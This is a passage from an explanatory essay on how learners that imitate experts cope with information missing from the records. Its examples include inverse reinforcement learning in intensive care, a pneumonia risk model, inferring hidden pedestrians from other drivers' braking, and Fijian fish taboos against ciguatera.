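Here z_n is the adjustment for episode n, x_nt is the recorded situation at time t, and a_nt is what the expert did. π* is the best policy under the adjusted reward, and ζ is the amount of mismatch allowed. If every adjustment is zero, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If z_n encoded all the expert's actions, it would fit them perfectly without explaining them, so the method looks for the smallest adjustment that is enough.

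"Smallest" only means something on a fixed scale, a problem that also affects the teaching risk. If the reward multiplied z_n by a weight that the algorithm could change, the algorithm could shrink z_n and enlarge the weight without changing any decision. Benac and colleagues therefore add the adjustments directly to a shared reward r̄:

r(z_n, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) · z_{n,k,a}

The function κ is 1 when the recorded situation x is at a reference point μ_k and falls towards 0 as x moves away from it. Each number in z_n therefore makes one action more or less attractive near one reference point. The size of the adjustment is the sum of the absolute values of these numbers. It counts once per episode, however many decisions the adjustment affects.

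The algorithm works in two phases. The first keeps all adjustments at zero and fits the shared reward, so that the recorded variables explain as much as they can. The second freezes the shared reward and fits the adjustments, the reference points, and the network that estimates each action's long-run value. A penalty keeps this network close to its first-phase version wherever the adjustment is zero, so any improvement has to come from the adjustments.

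A rough calculation for the blood-pressure example shows what the size of the adjustment measures. The model makes an action's probability proportional to e^(value/0.3). After the first phase, B has a probability of 75%, so its value exceeds A's by 0.3 × ln 3, or 0.33 units of reward. For a patient who received A, raising A's probability to 99% requires its value to exceed B's by 1.38, so the adjustment must be 1.71. For a patient who received B, raising B's probability to 99% takes an adjustment of 1.05. The average over all patients is 1.21. Even patients who received B, the usual treatment, need an adjustment, because their treatment was also uncertain without the blood-pressure reading.

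### Tests on navigation, chemotherapy and intensive care

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents moving through a square. The learner sees only the agent's position, while the expert also knows a hidden yes-or-no fact that determines whether to turn left or right at the centre. An ordinary learner matched 99.9% of the expert's actions elsewhere but only 67.9% at the centre, and the adjustments raised the figure at the centre to 99.6%. Two harder versions add a second turn, which depends on the same hidden fact in one version and on a separate hidden fact in the other.

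The second test uses a simulator of brain-tumour treatment, in which the expert decides each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. The researchers hid different parts of the patient's condition from the learner. The third test uses real records of 1,684 intensive-care admissions of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, taken from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Each hour, the doctors gave fluids, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), both or neither.

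| Test | What the learner sees | Actions matched without adjustments | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden fact | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden facts | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All but one tissue measure | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
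| Chemotherapy | Two tissue measures and the month | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | The month only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | 14 clinical variables and the time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | The time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | The time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation figures count only decisions at the turns. Sizes can be compared within each test but not between tests, because the tests differ in their actions, variables and number of reference points.

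The last column is the most informative. In navigation, the adjustment roughly doubled when there were two hidden facts, but a second turn governed by the same fact did not increase it. In intensive care, adding weakly predictive variables hardly changed the adjustment, while adding all the clinical variables cut it by more than half. The adjustment therefore seems to depend much more on how much the missing information matters for decisions than on how many variables are missing.

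The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. The algorithm fits each episode's adjustment to the actions in that same episode, and Benac and colleagues report no accuracy on held-out episodes. A new patient would have no adjustment until a doctor had made some decisions, so the 89.4% measures how well the method redescribes past treatment, not how well it would predict the next treatment. This is clear in the intensive-care rows, where the final accuracy is slightly higher when the learner sees only the time than when it sees everything. Benac and colleagues set their figure of about 90% against 50% to 60% for earlier methods on the same task, but the 63.2% without adjustments is a fairer comparison. They also used only one set of demonstrations per experiment and give no margins of error.

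### What a small adjustment can hide

An adjustment is necessary only when the same recorded situation leads to different actions. If gas is always over the painted tile in the factory, the worker always avoids the tile, so the adjustments would be close to zero. The method can therefore reveal a proxy only if the proxy is unreliable.

The chemotherapy test shows a milder version of the same problem. The month alone accounts for 87.9% of the expert's decisions, because nearly all the simulated patients are of one type and on a similar treatment schedule. The month is a proxy for the state of the tumour. A learner that sees only the month could do fairly well with these patients and then treat a patient with a faster-growing tumour at the wrong times. The adjustment of 1.65 reflects how well the month stands in for the tumour only in this group.

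When the proxy fails, the method can show where. Given only the month, the ordinary learner made most of its mistakes around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method made large adjustments near those months. A researcher could then look for whatever differed between patients at those times. Benac and colleagues say the method cannot recover the missing variable itself, but they suggest using the size of the adjustments to decide whether to collect better data or to choose algorithms that tolerate gaps. Unlike the causal criteria for safe copying, the measure does not require a diagram of what influences what.

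### Missing information or bad decisions

Suppose the doctors in the blood-pressure example had ignored the reading and given Treatment A to a random quarter of their patients. The records would follow the same pattern, and the average adjustment would again be 1.21. The method would also count a doctor's personal habit, such as always giving extra fluids, as missing information, because the habit makes one patient's treatment consistently different from another's. The size of the adjustment measures missing information only if the doctors were nearly optimal.

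*Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) made the opposite assumption with the same hospital database. Benac and a co-author contributed to both studies. Bovenzi and colleagues used the records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They inferred a reward from all the patients' treatment and scored each case by how far the doctors' choices fell short of the best choices under that reward. In their main analysis, they discarded the worst-scoring half and inferred the reward again from the rest.

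This procedure could remove noise, but also the evidence of a hidden hazard. In a factory hall where gas is rare, the worker's few unexplained detours are the only sign of it, and the procedure would discard them as lapses. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that doctors face different patients and resources, and that an inaccurate first model could make the procedure discard relevant data.

They also found no significant link between the discarded cases and death in hospital for either disease (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). This does not settle which assumption is right, because a higher death rate among the discarded cases could have come from bad decisions or from patients being sicker than their records suggested, even if the decisions were good. Bovenzi and colleagues note that death is a crude measure of care and propose looking at how soon patients' readings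 return to normal.

The choice of assumption can change what a study appears to show about fairness. Under the inferred reward, Black patients with low blood pressure stood to gain more from the consensus treatment than White patients, which Bovenzi and colleagues interpret as a sign of unequal care. That interpretation may be correct and fits earlier research, but an unrecorded medical difference between the groups could produce the same gap. Researchers need evidence from outside the treatment records to tell these explanations apart. They could ask doctors why they departed from the consensus, or add a measurement they suspect is relevant to the dataset and see whether the departures become predictable.

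### What constraint learners track in intensive care

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) describes intensive-care doctors as adjusting treatment based on both recorded measurements and "unrecorded clinical judgment". A constraint learner trained on such records can learn rules only about the recorded measurements.

Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, learned safety constraints from MIMIC-III records of sepsis and mechanical ventilation. They wanted to prevent the dangerous doses that other learning algorithms recommend. Vasopressor doses are typically 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and doses above 0.75 are associated with higher mortality. Doctors exceeded 0.75 in 2.27% of cases, while an earlier learning algorithm recommended doing so in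 7.44%.

The learner cannot try dangerous treatments on patients, so Fang and colleagues built a model that imitates both the doctors' treatment and the patients' responses. They then used it to generate cases with an unrealistically good result as the target, which pushed it towards aggressive treatment. The constraint learner assigns a high penalty to these generated cases and a low one to the doctors' real cases. It also uses each patient's history, because doctors treat patients with the same current readings differently if those readings developed differently.

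The learned cost rises with a standard organ failure score, with blood lactate, and when blood pressure and heart rate leave their normal ranges. These all indicate how ill a patient is, so the cost seems to be largely a measure of severity, whereas a constraint should rule out particular treatments for particular patients. Fang and colleagues found that mortality rises with the learned cost and conclude that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions. But sicker patients die more often even with perfect care, so mortality would also rise with a measure of severity.

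The policy trained with this cost never gave a vasopressor dose above 0.75, and its highest was 0.11. Fang and colleagues consider this suitably cautious, since a policy trained with hand-written dose limits gave practically no vasopressor. But 0.11 is at the bottom of the typical range, so the learner never gives the larger doses that doctors use for some patients. Some of those doses may have been mistakes, and others responses to something poorly recorded. The method assumes that the doctors' decisions were optimal and respected every constraint, which would mean the high doses were allowed, but Fang and colleagues list this assumption as unrealistic.

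It is also hard to tell whether the policy would save lives. Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, and selected the half whose actual doses were closest to those the policy recommended. If survivors make up much more than 50% of the selected half, the policy resembles treatment that went well. Survivors made up 60.0% for the policy with the learned constraint and 58.9% for the same learner without any constraint. This test favours policies that recommend little medication, because doctors give less to less ill patients, who survive more often. When the researchers compared only the vasopressor doses, even the policy that gave practically none scored about 60%.

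Fang and colleagues report that the learned cost captures "hidden variables", because it rises when average blood pressure is abnormal and when a patient scores badly on NEWS2, a warning score calculated from vital signs. But average blood pressure is one of the learner's 48 inputs, which also include most of the vital signs behind NEWS2, so the test shows that the cost responds to information the learner already has. A test for hidden variables would remove blood pressure from the inputs, retrain the learner and compare the new cost with the withheld readings. Fang and colleagues also mention factors that were not recorded, such as medical history and certain drugs, but those would be much harder to check.

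Researchers can also write the rules down instead of inferring them. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) takes its constraints from published sepsis guidelines, such as not giving high doses of vasopressors before adequate fluids. The doctors in the records broke these rules 7.9% of the time. Learners without the constraints broke them 13.1% or 18.2% of the time, depending on how much of the record they used, and adding the constraints reduced these rates to 5.3% and 7.8%, respectively. People know the reason for a written rule, so they can judge whether it still applies in a new hospital. The doctors' 7.9% rate remains ambiguous because some violations may have been errors and others justified exceptions.

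### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

The best-known case of missing information in hospital data involves a model that predicts deaths instead of copying decisions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the systems learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

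The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model had variables for asthma and survival but none for the extra care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that asthmatics have a lower risk only if they receive quick and aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who could stay at home might have withheld the care that made these patients appear low-risk.

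The reversal can be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that pneumonia kills 20% of asthmatics who stay at home and 5% of those in intensive care, and that doctors send 95% of them to intensive care. The records will show a death rate of 5.75%, well below the 10.86% for all patients in Caruana and colleagues' data. If the hospital then sends all asthmatics home because their recorded risk is low, the rate rises to 20%. Following the model's advice causes a shift even at the same site, because it changes the care that the prediction depended on.

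The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the asthma error in the networks, but they could not see what other similar errors the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also receive extra care and therefore look safe to send home.

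Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, but it also learned that asthma lowers the risk. It rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective too, and the researchers suspect the same explanation. The model shows the effect of each of its 46 variables as a graph. A doctor can spot the asthma error there and remove or redraw the graph, but only if they already know that asthma is dangerous. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the error, because predicting that asthmatics survive makes the model more accurate on those records. Caruana (2022) says in a talk that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under existing care, but not for deciding on treatment.

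This failure differs from a mistaken constraint in two ways. The unrecorded variable here is the experts' response to the danger, while in the factory it is the danger itself. The error also makes the learner less careful around the warning sign, whereas the factory robot avoids its warning sign even when there is no gas. A constraint learner trained on the doctors' admissions could have inferred a rule against sending asthmatics home, because the doctors never or hardly ever did so. That rule would have been right, even though the learner could not have explained it. By contrast, a model trained on the factory's accident log would rate the grating as one of the safest places in the hall, because people avoid it and so nobody gets hurt there.

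The pneumonia data also reflect things the doctors noticed but did not write down. When doctors had not ordered a blood test for urea, the dataset recorded the result as zero, and the model gave these patients a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. A missing result therefore partly reflects the doctor's impression of the patient, though it would not in a hospital that tests everyone.

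### Other drivers' braking as evidence of a pedestrian

Self-driving car researchers use this kind of trace deliberately. When a car in the next lane blocks the view of a crosswalk and starts to brake, a constraint learner might infer a rule to always slow down at that crosswalk. *People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the braking as evidence that someone is probably crossing now. Its learner sees the driver slow down and tries to work out the unseen cause, whereas in the driving example in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, reward inference fails because the records omit how sharply the car in front slowed down.

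The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a map m of the hidden area after the driver takes action a:

P(m | a) = P(a | m) × P(m) / P(a)

The important part is P(a | m), a model of how drivers behave with and without a pedestrian in the area. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a pedestrian behind the other car, and drivers brake 80% of the time when they see one and 5% of the time otherwise. If the driver brakes, the probability of a pedestrian rises to 64%. If the driver keeps going, it falls to 2.3%.

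Afolabi and colleagues built their driver model from five people using a driving simulator. In 1,440 trials, each person approached a crosswalk where a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop half the time. The researchers grouped the drivers' recent speed, acceleration and distance from the crosswalk into ten typical patterns. A second, simulated car that could not see the pedestrian then used these patterns to fill in its map. The map's average error, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 1.085 with the standard method to 0.169. The standard method had no information about the hidden area, which left a lot of room for improvement. The same five people also supplied the data for both the model and the test.

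The results on real roads were more mixed. The researchers used 346 short video clips of drivers and pedestrians at crossings, and calculated the probability the method gave to the pedestrian's true position. Spreading the probability evenly over the hidden area gave 0.064.

| What the driver was doing | Probability given to the pedestrian's true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
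| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stopped car made the estimate four times better, but a fast-moving car made it 32 times worse. Afolabi and colleagues explain that a steady speed is weak evidence of what is ahead, and that their data contained few such cases. This error is the more worrying one for safety because it raises the self-driving car's estimate of the probability that a place is empty when a person is in it. On this evidence, a self-driving car could reasonably slow down when another driver brakes, but it should be much more reluctant to go ahead because another driver keeps a steady speed.

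Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021) address part of this problem in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*. They note that a driver may keep a constant speed either on an empty road or in moving traffic, so a single best guess about the hidden area can be badly wrong. Their method matches one second of a driver's movement to up to 100 possible maps of the area ahead, each with its own probability. It then combines the evidence from several drivers and always leaves some weight on "unknown". It outperformed versions of the earlier method on traffic recorded from above at a real intersection without traffic lights.

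The alternative is to assume the worst about every hidden area. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early systems that planned for an endlessly long vehicle emerging from every blind spot at top speed. This is safe in principle, but it can bring dense traffic to a standstill, and such unpredictable driving can be dangerous too. Newer systems use the movements of visible road users to predict where hidden ones are and where they will go.

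Some inferences lead a car to move rather than slow down. In one scenario from *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), a car is waiting to join a main road. A driver on that road has stopped for a long time, does not seem to want to turn, and has left a gap. The waiting car infers that the only rational explanation is that another vehicle, hidden behind a building, is blocking the road, and it turns left through the gap. If the driver had instead stopped to read a message, they might start moving again just as the waiting car pulled out.

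### What the learner needs to infer a present hazard

The learner first needs a variable for the hazard. The self-driving car cannot see the pedestrian, but its map includes a place where one could be, so it can try to infer whether that place is occupied. The factory robot has no such variable for gas. In the motorway benchmark, the learner received both the variable and its current value. These road studies are a harder test because the value is hidden, but they still don't test a hazard that the learner cannot represent.

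Someone also has to know where the hazard is while the learner studies how people react to it. Afolabi and colleagues knew where the simulated pedestrian was, and Itkina and colleagues had a view from above. In the factory, the owner could lend the robot a gas sensor for a few weeks and record how often workers turn aside with and without gas. After the sensor was gone, the robot could estimate the chance of gas from the workers' movements, even at the second plant, where gas collects in a bare concrete pit. A rule about gratings would not help there, but a worker walking around the pit would still warn the robot.

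This works only while a competent person is near the hazard and reacts to it in the way the robot has learned. A new workforce with different habits could mislead the robot, just as a rule about gratings could fail if the gas began to collect elsewhere. Afolabi and colleagues say their own method depends strongly on the places and situations in the training data.

The most dangerous case is when the person cannot perceive the hazard. In the crosswalk calculation, a driver whose view is blocked will usually keep going whether or not there is a pedestrian, so the probability of a pedestrian should stay at 10%. A car that treats the driver's view as clear will lower it to 2.3%. The factory robot would make the same mistake with a worker who can no longer smell the gas.

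## Field studies of food rules whose reasons are unknown

People can avoid a hazard they cannot detect by following a rule handed down to them, and some food customs are rules of this kind. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, pregnant and breastfeeding women give up certain fish, apparently because of a toxin that nobody on the island can detect. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied this custom in three villages of 100 to 250 people, where reef fish are the main source of protein.

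The toxin causes ciguatera, the most common fish poisoning in the tropics. Microscopic algae on seaweed and dead coral produce it, and it builds up along the food chain, most often reaching dangerous levels in large predatory fish. Ciguatoxins have no smell or taste, and cooking does not destroy them (Smith, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026, *Risk of ciguatoxins is shaped by Gambierdiscus community structure*). Victims get diarrhoea, aching joints and tingling skin, and cool water may seem to burn them. The toxin can also harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. On Yasawa, 58% of a random sample of 60 adults remembered at least one poisoning, and the worst symptoms lasted about a week on average.

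Seventy mothers went through a checklist of 17 foods and said which ones were taboo in pregnancy. At least 87% named each of moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. At most 37% named any one of the other 12 foods. Most of the women had also mentioned red snapper, another well-known carrier of the toxin, before they saw the checklist.

Fewer than 5% of the women said they had learned any of this from their own experience. Most had learned it from mothers and grandmothers, and in two of the villages about a quarter had also learned from "wise women", older women known for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Henrich and Henrich argue that this pattern can produce useful customs that nobody understands, because if each generation tends to copy its healthiest and most successful members, practices that keep people healthy will spread, whatever reasons people give for them.

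The demonstrators in this case don't know the crucial variable either. The women agree that the forbidden fish can harm a baby, but not on how. If a learner asked them for the reason, their answer would be sincere but would not help the learner tell a toxic barracuda from a safe one.

### Poisoning rates in pregnancy and breastfeeding

If the taboos work, women should have fewer poisonings while they observe them. Henrich and Henrich compared different periods in the same women's lives, because nearly all women observe the taboos and those who ignore them could not serve as a comparison group. Their interviewers took reproductive histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, and asked when each poisoning had happened. The last column below is calculated from their rates.

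| Period of a woman's life | Poisonings per 100 women per year | Change from ordinary adult life |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0 | |
| Whole pregnancy | 4.3 | −39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8 | −31% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7 | −61% |

The study's abstract gives the reduction as 30% in pregnancy and 60% in breastfeeding. The breastfeeding figure agrees with the table, but the reduction over the whole of pregnancy is 39%. The abstract's 30% matches the last 28 weeks, which are the fairer test of the taboos because many women feel sick in the first three months and avoid all fish, including the permitted kinds.

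These percentages are based on few poisonings. The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding, so the rates imply roughly 9 poisonings during pregnancy, compared with 14 at the ordinary rate, and about 10 during breastfeeding, compared with 25. The women reported all of these poisonings from memory, sometimes many years later.

Henrich and Henrich report p-values of about 0.001 or lower, but these probably overstate the evidence. Poisonings are rare and pregnancies are short, so a woman who has been poisoned once was most likely not pregnant at the time. Most women would therefore show a lower rate in pregnancy than outside it even if the risk never changed, and this affects a test that ranks the differences between each woman's two rates.

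The researchers acknowledge that their figures "do not decisively show" that the taboos reduce poisoning, because something else about pregnancy or breastfeeding may lower the rate. They doubt that the women simply ate less fish, since breastfeeding women need more calories and report craving fish.

Women have the fewest poisonings while breastfeeding, even though they relax the taboos then. When they start to breastfeed, the share who avoid shark falls from 87% to 52%, and the share who avoid turtle falls from 90% to 30%. The researchers suggest that pregnancy makes women more sensitive to toxins, so the same meal is more likely to make them ill. This is plausible, but it would mean that the poisoning rates reflect changes in the women's bodies as well as in their diet.

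The 31% drop in late pregnancy is also smaller than one might expect. When 43 villagers named the fish behind their latest poisoning, the four most common answers were barracuda, red snapper, rock cod and moray eel, all of them taboo in pregnancy. These four must account for more than half of the cases, so a woman who gave them all up should have cut her risk by more than 31%, unless she was more sensitive to the toxin, misremembered a date, broke the taboo or ate the toxin in a permitted fish.

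### Species as a sign of the toxin

The taboos forbid whole kinds of fish, although the danger varies from one fish to another. According to the study's supplement, *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, many members of the suspect species, and sometimes most, carry no toxin or too little to make anyone ill. The amount also varies with place and time, and only complex laboratory tests can detect the toxin. Species is therefore a proxy for danger, and most of the forbidden fish a Yasawan woman refuses would probably have done her no harm.

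Other villagers eat these fish regularly. The researchers recorded 1,082 speared fish over a year, and the forbidden kinds made up 17.3% of their total weight. This figure excludes most of the sharks and barracuda, which the men catch with hook and line. A woman loses little by refusing a fish needlessly, because she can still eat most other fish, including the seven kinds the men spear most often.

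Many women also use size as a proxy. In 80% of their unprompted lists, they named broad groups such as "poison fish" or "sliced fish" (fish so large that a cook has to cut them up with a bush knife). Sharks and turtles count as sliced fish. Islanders do not consider either to be poison fish, but pregnant women still avoid them, so the custom goes beyond what villagers have learned from their own poisonings.

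That could mean that the custom contains knowledge no individual has, or that it forbids two safe foods. The study does not show which is true, because Henrich and Henrich took their list of toxic species from the scientific literature and do not report testing fish from Yasawa's reefs. Turtles and moray eels are also prized foods on the island, so a custom that reserved the best catches for other people would forbid some of the same animals. The overlap with toxic species therefore does not prove that poisoning shaped the rule.

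In other places, species can be a much stronger sign that a fish is unsafe. *The Occurrence, Distribution, and Toxicity of High-Risk Ciguatera Fish Species* reports that most of the snappers and groupers its researchers caught at two islands in Kiribati were unsafe to eat. The same taboo would have prevented more poisonings there per fish refused.

### A taboo that spread to harmless eels

Nineteen percent of the Yasawan women also avoided freshwater eels during pregnancy, although these eels are not toxic. Henrich and Henrich suspected that these women had extended the moray taboo to a similar-looking animal. The painted-tile calculation produced a similar error when a ban on all paint also covered a safe tile.

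The researchers first checked whether islanders see the two eels as similar. They asked 55 adults which of three named animals differed most from the other two. The 60 sets of three covered ten kinds of animal, including humans, lobsters, sharks and both eels, and each pair of kinds appeared four times. A clustering analysis placed freshwater eels next to morays, and porcupine fish next to puffer fish, which islanders avoid at all times. The eels could have ended up far apart because they live in different habitats. But Henrich and Henrich note that the test cannot show that islanders see these pairs as the most similar of all, because it included only eight kinds besides each pair.

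The next test compared women who avoided freshwater eels with women who did not. Resemblance should matter most to a woman who has received unclear or conflicting advice, for example if her mother permits freshwater eels and her aunt forbids them. She has probably received unclear advice about other foods too, so her answers about those foods should differ more from the majority's. Women who avoided freshwater eels gave the majority's answer for 87% of the other foods, compared with 93% for women who did not (one-tailed p = 0.016). The corresponding figures for porcupine fish were 84% and 94%.

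With 16 other foods on the list, the gap for eels amounts to about one answer per woman. The gap fits the researchers' explanation, but a woman who tends to say yes when an interviewer reads out a list would produce the same gap even if she had not compared the two kinds of eel. No woman mentioned freshwater eels before the checklist, so this taboo may also be weaker than 19% suggests.

Women seem to drop the extra taboo, whatever its origin, when it becomes more burdensome. During breastfeeding, when women need more food, only 5% avoided freshwater eels, while the taboo on morays remained widespread. A learner that could detect how burdensome its rules are might drop mistaken ones in the same way, although burden alone is not enough to identify them.

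### When the toxin moves

The Fijian custom seems to change slowly. In the early 1930s, an anthropologist at the opposite end of the country recorded pregnancy taboos on turtles and moray eels under the same name that women on Yasawa use today. The toxicity of fish can change much faster. On Mangareva, an island in French Polynesia, 60% of tested fish were toxic in 2012 and 28% in 2013, according to *Evaluating Age and Growth Relationship to Ciguatoxicity in Five Coral Reef Fish*.

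For *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* (2023), Lako, Naisilisili and colleagues collected similar reports from fishers and poisoning victims. People on Cicia, an island in eastern Fiji, said that the longface emperor on their reefs had never been toxic until recently. They considered coral trout safe there, while people elsewhere in Fiji considered it toxic. These perceptions match the variation that laboratory tests have found on other islands, though the researchers did not check them with such tests.

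Recorded fish poisonings in Fiji rose by 207% between 2008 and 2017, but the hospital figures combine ciguatera with other kinds of fish poisoning, and most cases never reach a hospital. A real increase in ciguatera could make the Yasawan taboos more or less useful. They would prevent more poisonings if more barracuda and moray eels became toxic, but would protect people less if the toxin spread to permitted fish, as it may have done with the emperors on Cicia. Nobody appears to have repeated the Yasawan measurements since 2010 to find out which has happened there.

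An outbreak on Rapa, the southernmost inhabited island of French Polynesia, shows that a rule about large predators could fail badly. Chinain, Gatti and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for the Range Expansion of Ciguatera in French Polynesia*, report that the island was reputed to be free of ciguatera until 2007. In 2009, 87 residents, about 18% of the population, went to the infirmary with fish poisoning, and two people died. Three species accounted for 80% of the reported events that year: the kingfish, which is a predator, and a chub and a parrotfish, which eat plants.

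The researchers tested 251 fish from around the island. Their screening test, which tends to overestimate toxicity, was positive for 85% of plant-eaters and 78% of predators. They found no link between a fish's size and its toxicity. Location mattered much more. Over 80% of fish tested positive in several northern bays and in the island's conservation area, compared with 7% in one southern bay.

Of the patients whose symptoms Chinain and colleagues compared, 84 had eaten plant-eating fish and 24 had eaten predators. Giving up predators and eating nothing in their place would have prevented at most 22% of those poisonings. But people would probably have replaced them with other fish, and so eaten more plant-eaters. On Yasawa, parrotfish are the second-largest part of the spear-fishing catch by weight, and pregnant women are generally free to eat the common kinds.

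Residents of Rapa got a new rule quickly because outsiders could measure the toxin. From January 2010, a public health programme advised them to avoid certain species and fishing areas and not to eat the head or guts. By 2012, poisoning cases had fallen by 80%, and the three main species accounted for only 12% of the fish involved. The researchers attribute part of the fall to the change in behaviour, but without a comparison island they cannot say how much was due to a natural decline in the toxin. Some of the remaining cases involved fish from new sites, which made up 35% of the fishing sites involved in 2012 and 44% in 2013.

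Experts who know about the toxin also use proxies, because testing every fish is expensive. After poisonings from large Spanish mackerel, Sydney's fish market stopped accepting any over 10 kg. But *Critical Review and Conceptual and Quantitative Models for the Transfer and Depuration* finds the evidence on size contradictory. For example, two studies of moray eels in Kiribati linked weight to toxicity, but an earlier one found no link. *Modelling the Bioaccumulation of Ciguatoxins in Parrotfish on the Great Barrier Reef* concludes that greater size is not a good sign of risk. The market's managers know what the weight limit is for, so they can drop it if the evidence shows that weight doesn't predict toxicity, but a Yasawan woman has no such evidence to consult.

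Smith and colleagues looked for a better proxy in the Cook Islands by comparing toxin levels in a small surgeonfish, which stays close to one place, with the algae growing there. The toxin levels were more closely related to the presence of one rare species of alga than to the total amount of related algae, and were unrelated to the fish's age or size. A map based on this alga and the surgeonfish could warn people about particular sites. It could also reduce needless avoidance of reef fish. Fear of ciguatera has led people there to replace reef fish with meat, and their health has suffered.

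Fijian communities have their own quicker checks. Some people stop eating suspect fish when an edible sea worm spawns in October or November, at the start of the warm season. Others cook the fish with a silver coin and look for discolouration, see whether flies avoid the fish, or feed some of it to a cat or dog. Lako and colleagues find no scientific basis for the coin test. If a family is still unsure, its older members eat the fish first, and children and pregnant or breastfeeding women eat it only if nobody falls ill.

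The last test gives evidence about the individual fish, which the species taboo does not. However, it works by exposing someone to the hazard, so nobody should build it into a robot. It also requires waiting, because the first symptoms on Rapa took between 1 and 72 hours to appear. A fish that does not make an adult ill might still contain enough toxin to harm a foetus.

Ciguatera has also reached places where people are unlikely to have inherited any rule about it. *A 15-Year Retrospective Review of Ciguatera in the Madeira Islands* describes the spread of the algae to temperate waters, including the Canary Islands, Madeira and parts of the Mediterranean. Whitworth (2026) reports in *Project results add to Ciguatera knowledge in Europe* that a European research project found the risk there is still only partly understood.

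### Cassava, bitterness and blind copying

Unlike ciguatoxin, the poison in cassava gives an eater warning. Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root and a staple food for more than 600 million people. It contains compounds that release cyanide when someone crushes or chews it. *Cyanide Content of Cassava Food Products Available in Australia* credits Indigenous peoples of the Amazon with developing ways to remove the cyanide, such as boiling, fermenting and grating.

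The Tukanoans of the north-west Amazon have an especially long process, which takes women about a quarter of their day. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide after each stage. It fell every time, until almost none was left. The Tukanoans do not know the chemistry, which raises the question of why they keep doing all this work.

Joseph Henrich, who co-wrote the Fijian study, argued in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that the Tukanoans would rarely see a case of cyanide poisoning, because their process works. Even if it worked badly, they would struggle to connect slow damage, such as a swollen thyroid or nerve problems, with something they ate every day. In his view, they go through the whole process because natural selection has favoured people who "place their faith in cultural inheritance" over their own intuitions.

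Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, reply that most of the process does not require such faith. The steps up to and including boiling remove most of the cyanide, make the cassava less bitter, and prevent it from causing immediate sickness. These steps were difficult to invent, but anyone who skips them will soon notice the effects. They are also the most laborious steps, so the benefits of the hardest work are the easiest to notice.

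Henrich's argument therefore depends mainly on the last step, in which women leave the mixture of fibre and starch to stand for a few days. This removes a small residue of cyanide that could do harm over years. Nobody could taste the residue or see its effects from one meal to the next. But Dufour told Mercier and Morin that the delay gave the bread a more sourdough-like taste and a better texture, both of which the Tukanoans prefer. She described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort".

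This weakens the case for blind copying but does not refute it. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may have copied the delay first and come to like the taste because they grew up with it. They suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. If most people preferred the rested kind, taste alone could keep the practice going, but if only Tukanoans did, custom would remain a good explanation. Nobody seems to have run this test. Because the custom and the taste always occur together in daily life, it makes sense to study copying in the laboratory as well.

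On either account, the cook has no concept of cyanide. Bitterness is a proxy for the large amount in the raw root, and sourness is a proxy for how long the mixture has rested. Cyanide-forming compounds in cassava increase during drought, according to *CRISPR-Cas9-mediated knockout of CYP79D1 and CYP79D2 in cassava attenuates toxic cyanogen production*. A cook who judges by bitterness might notice the increase and treat the roots for longer, while a cook who follows a fixed recipe would not. Neither would notice a larger residue once the bitterness had gone. A cook who wanted only the sour taste could also add vinegar instead of resting the mixture, which would leave the residue in the bread.

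### Practices that never arrived

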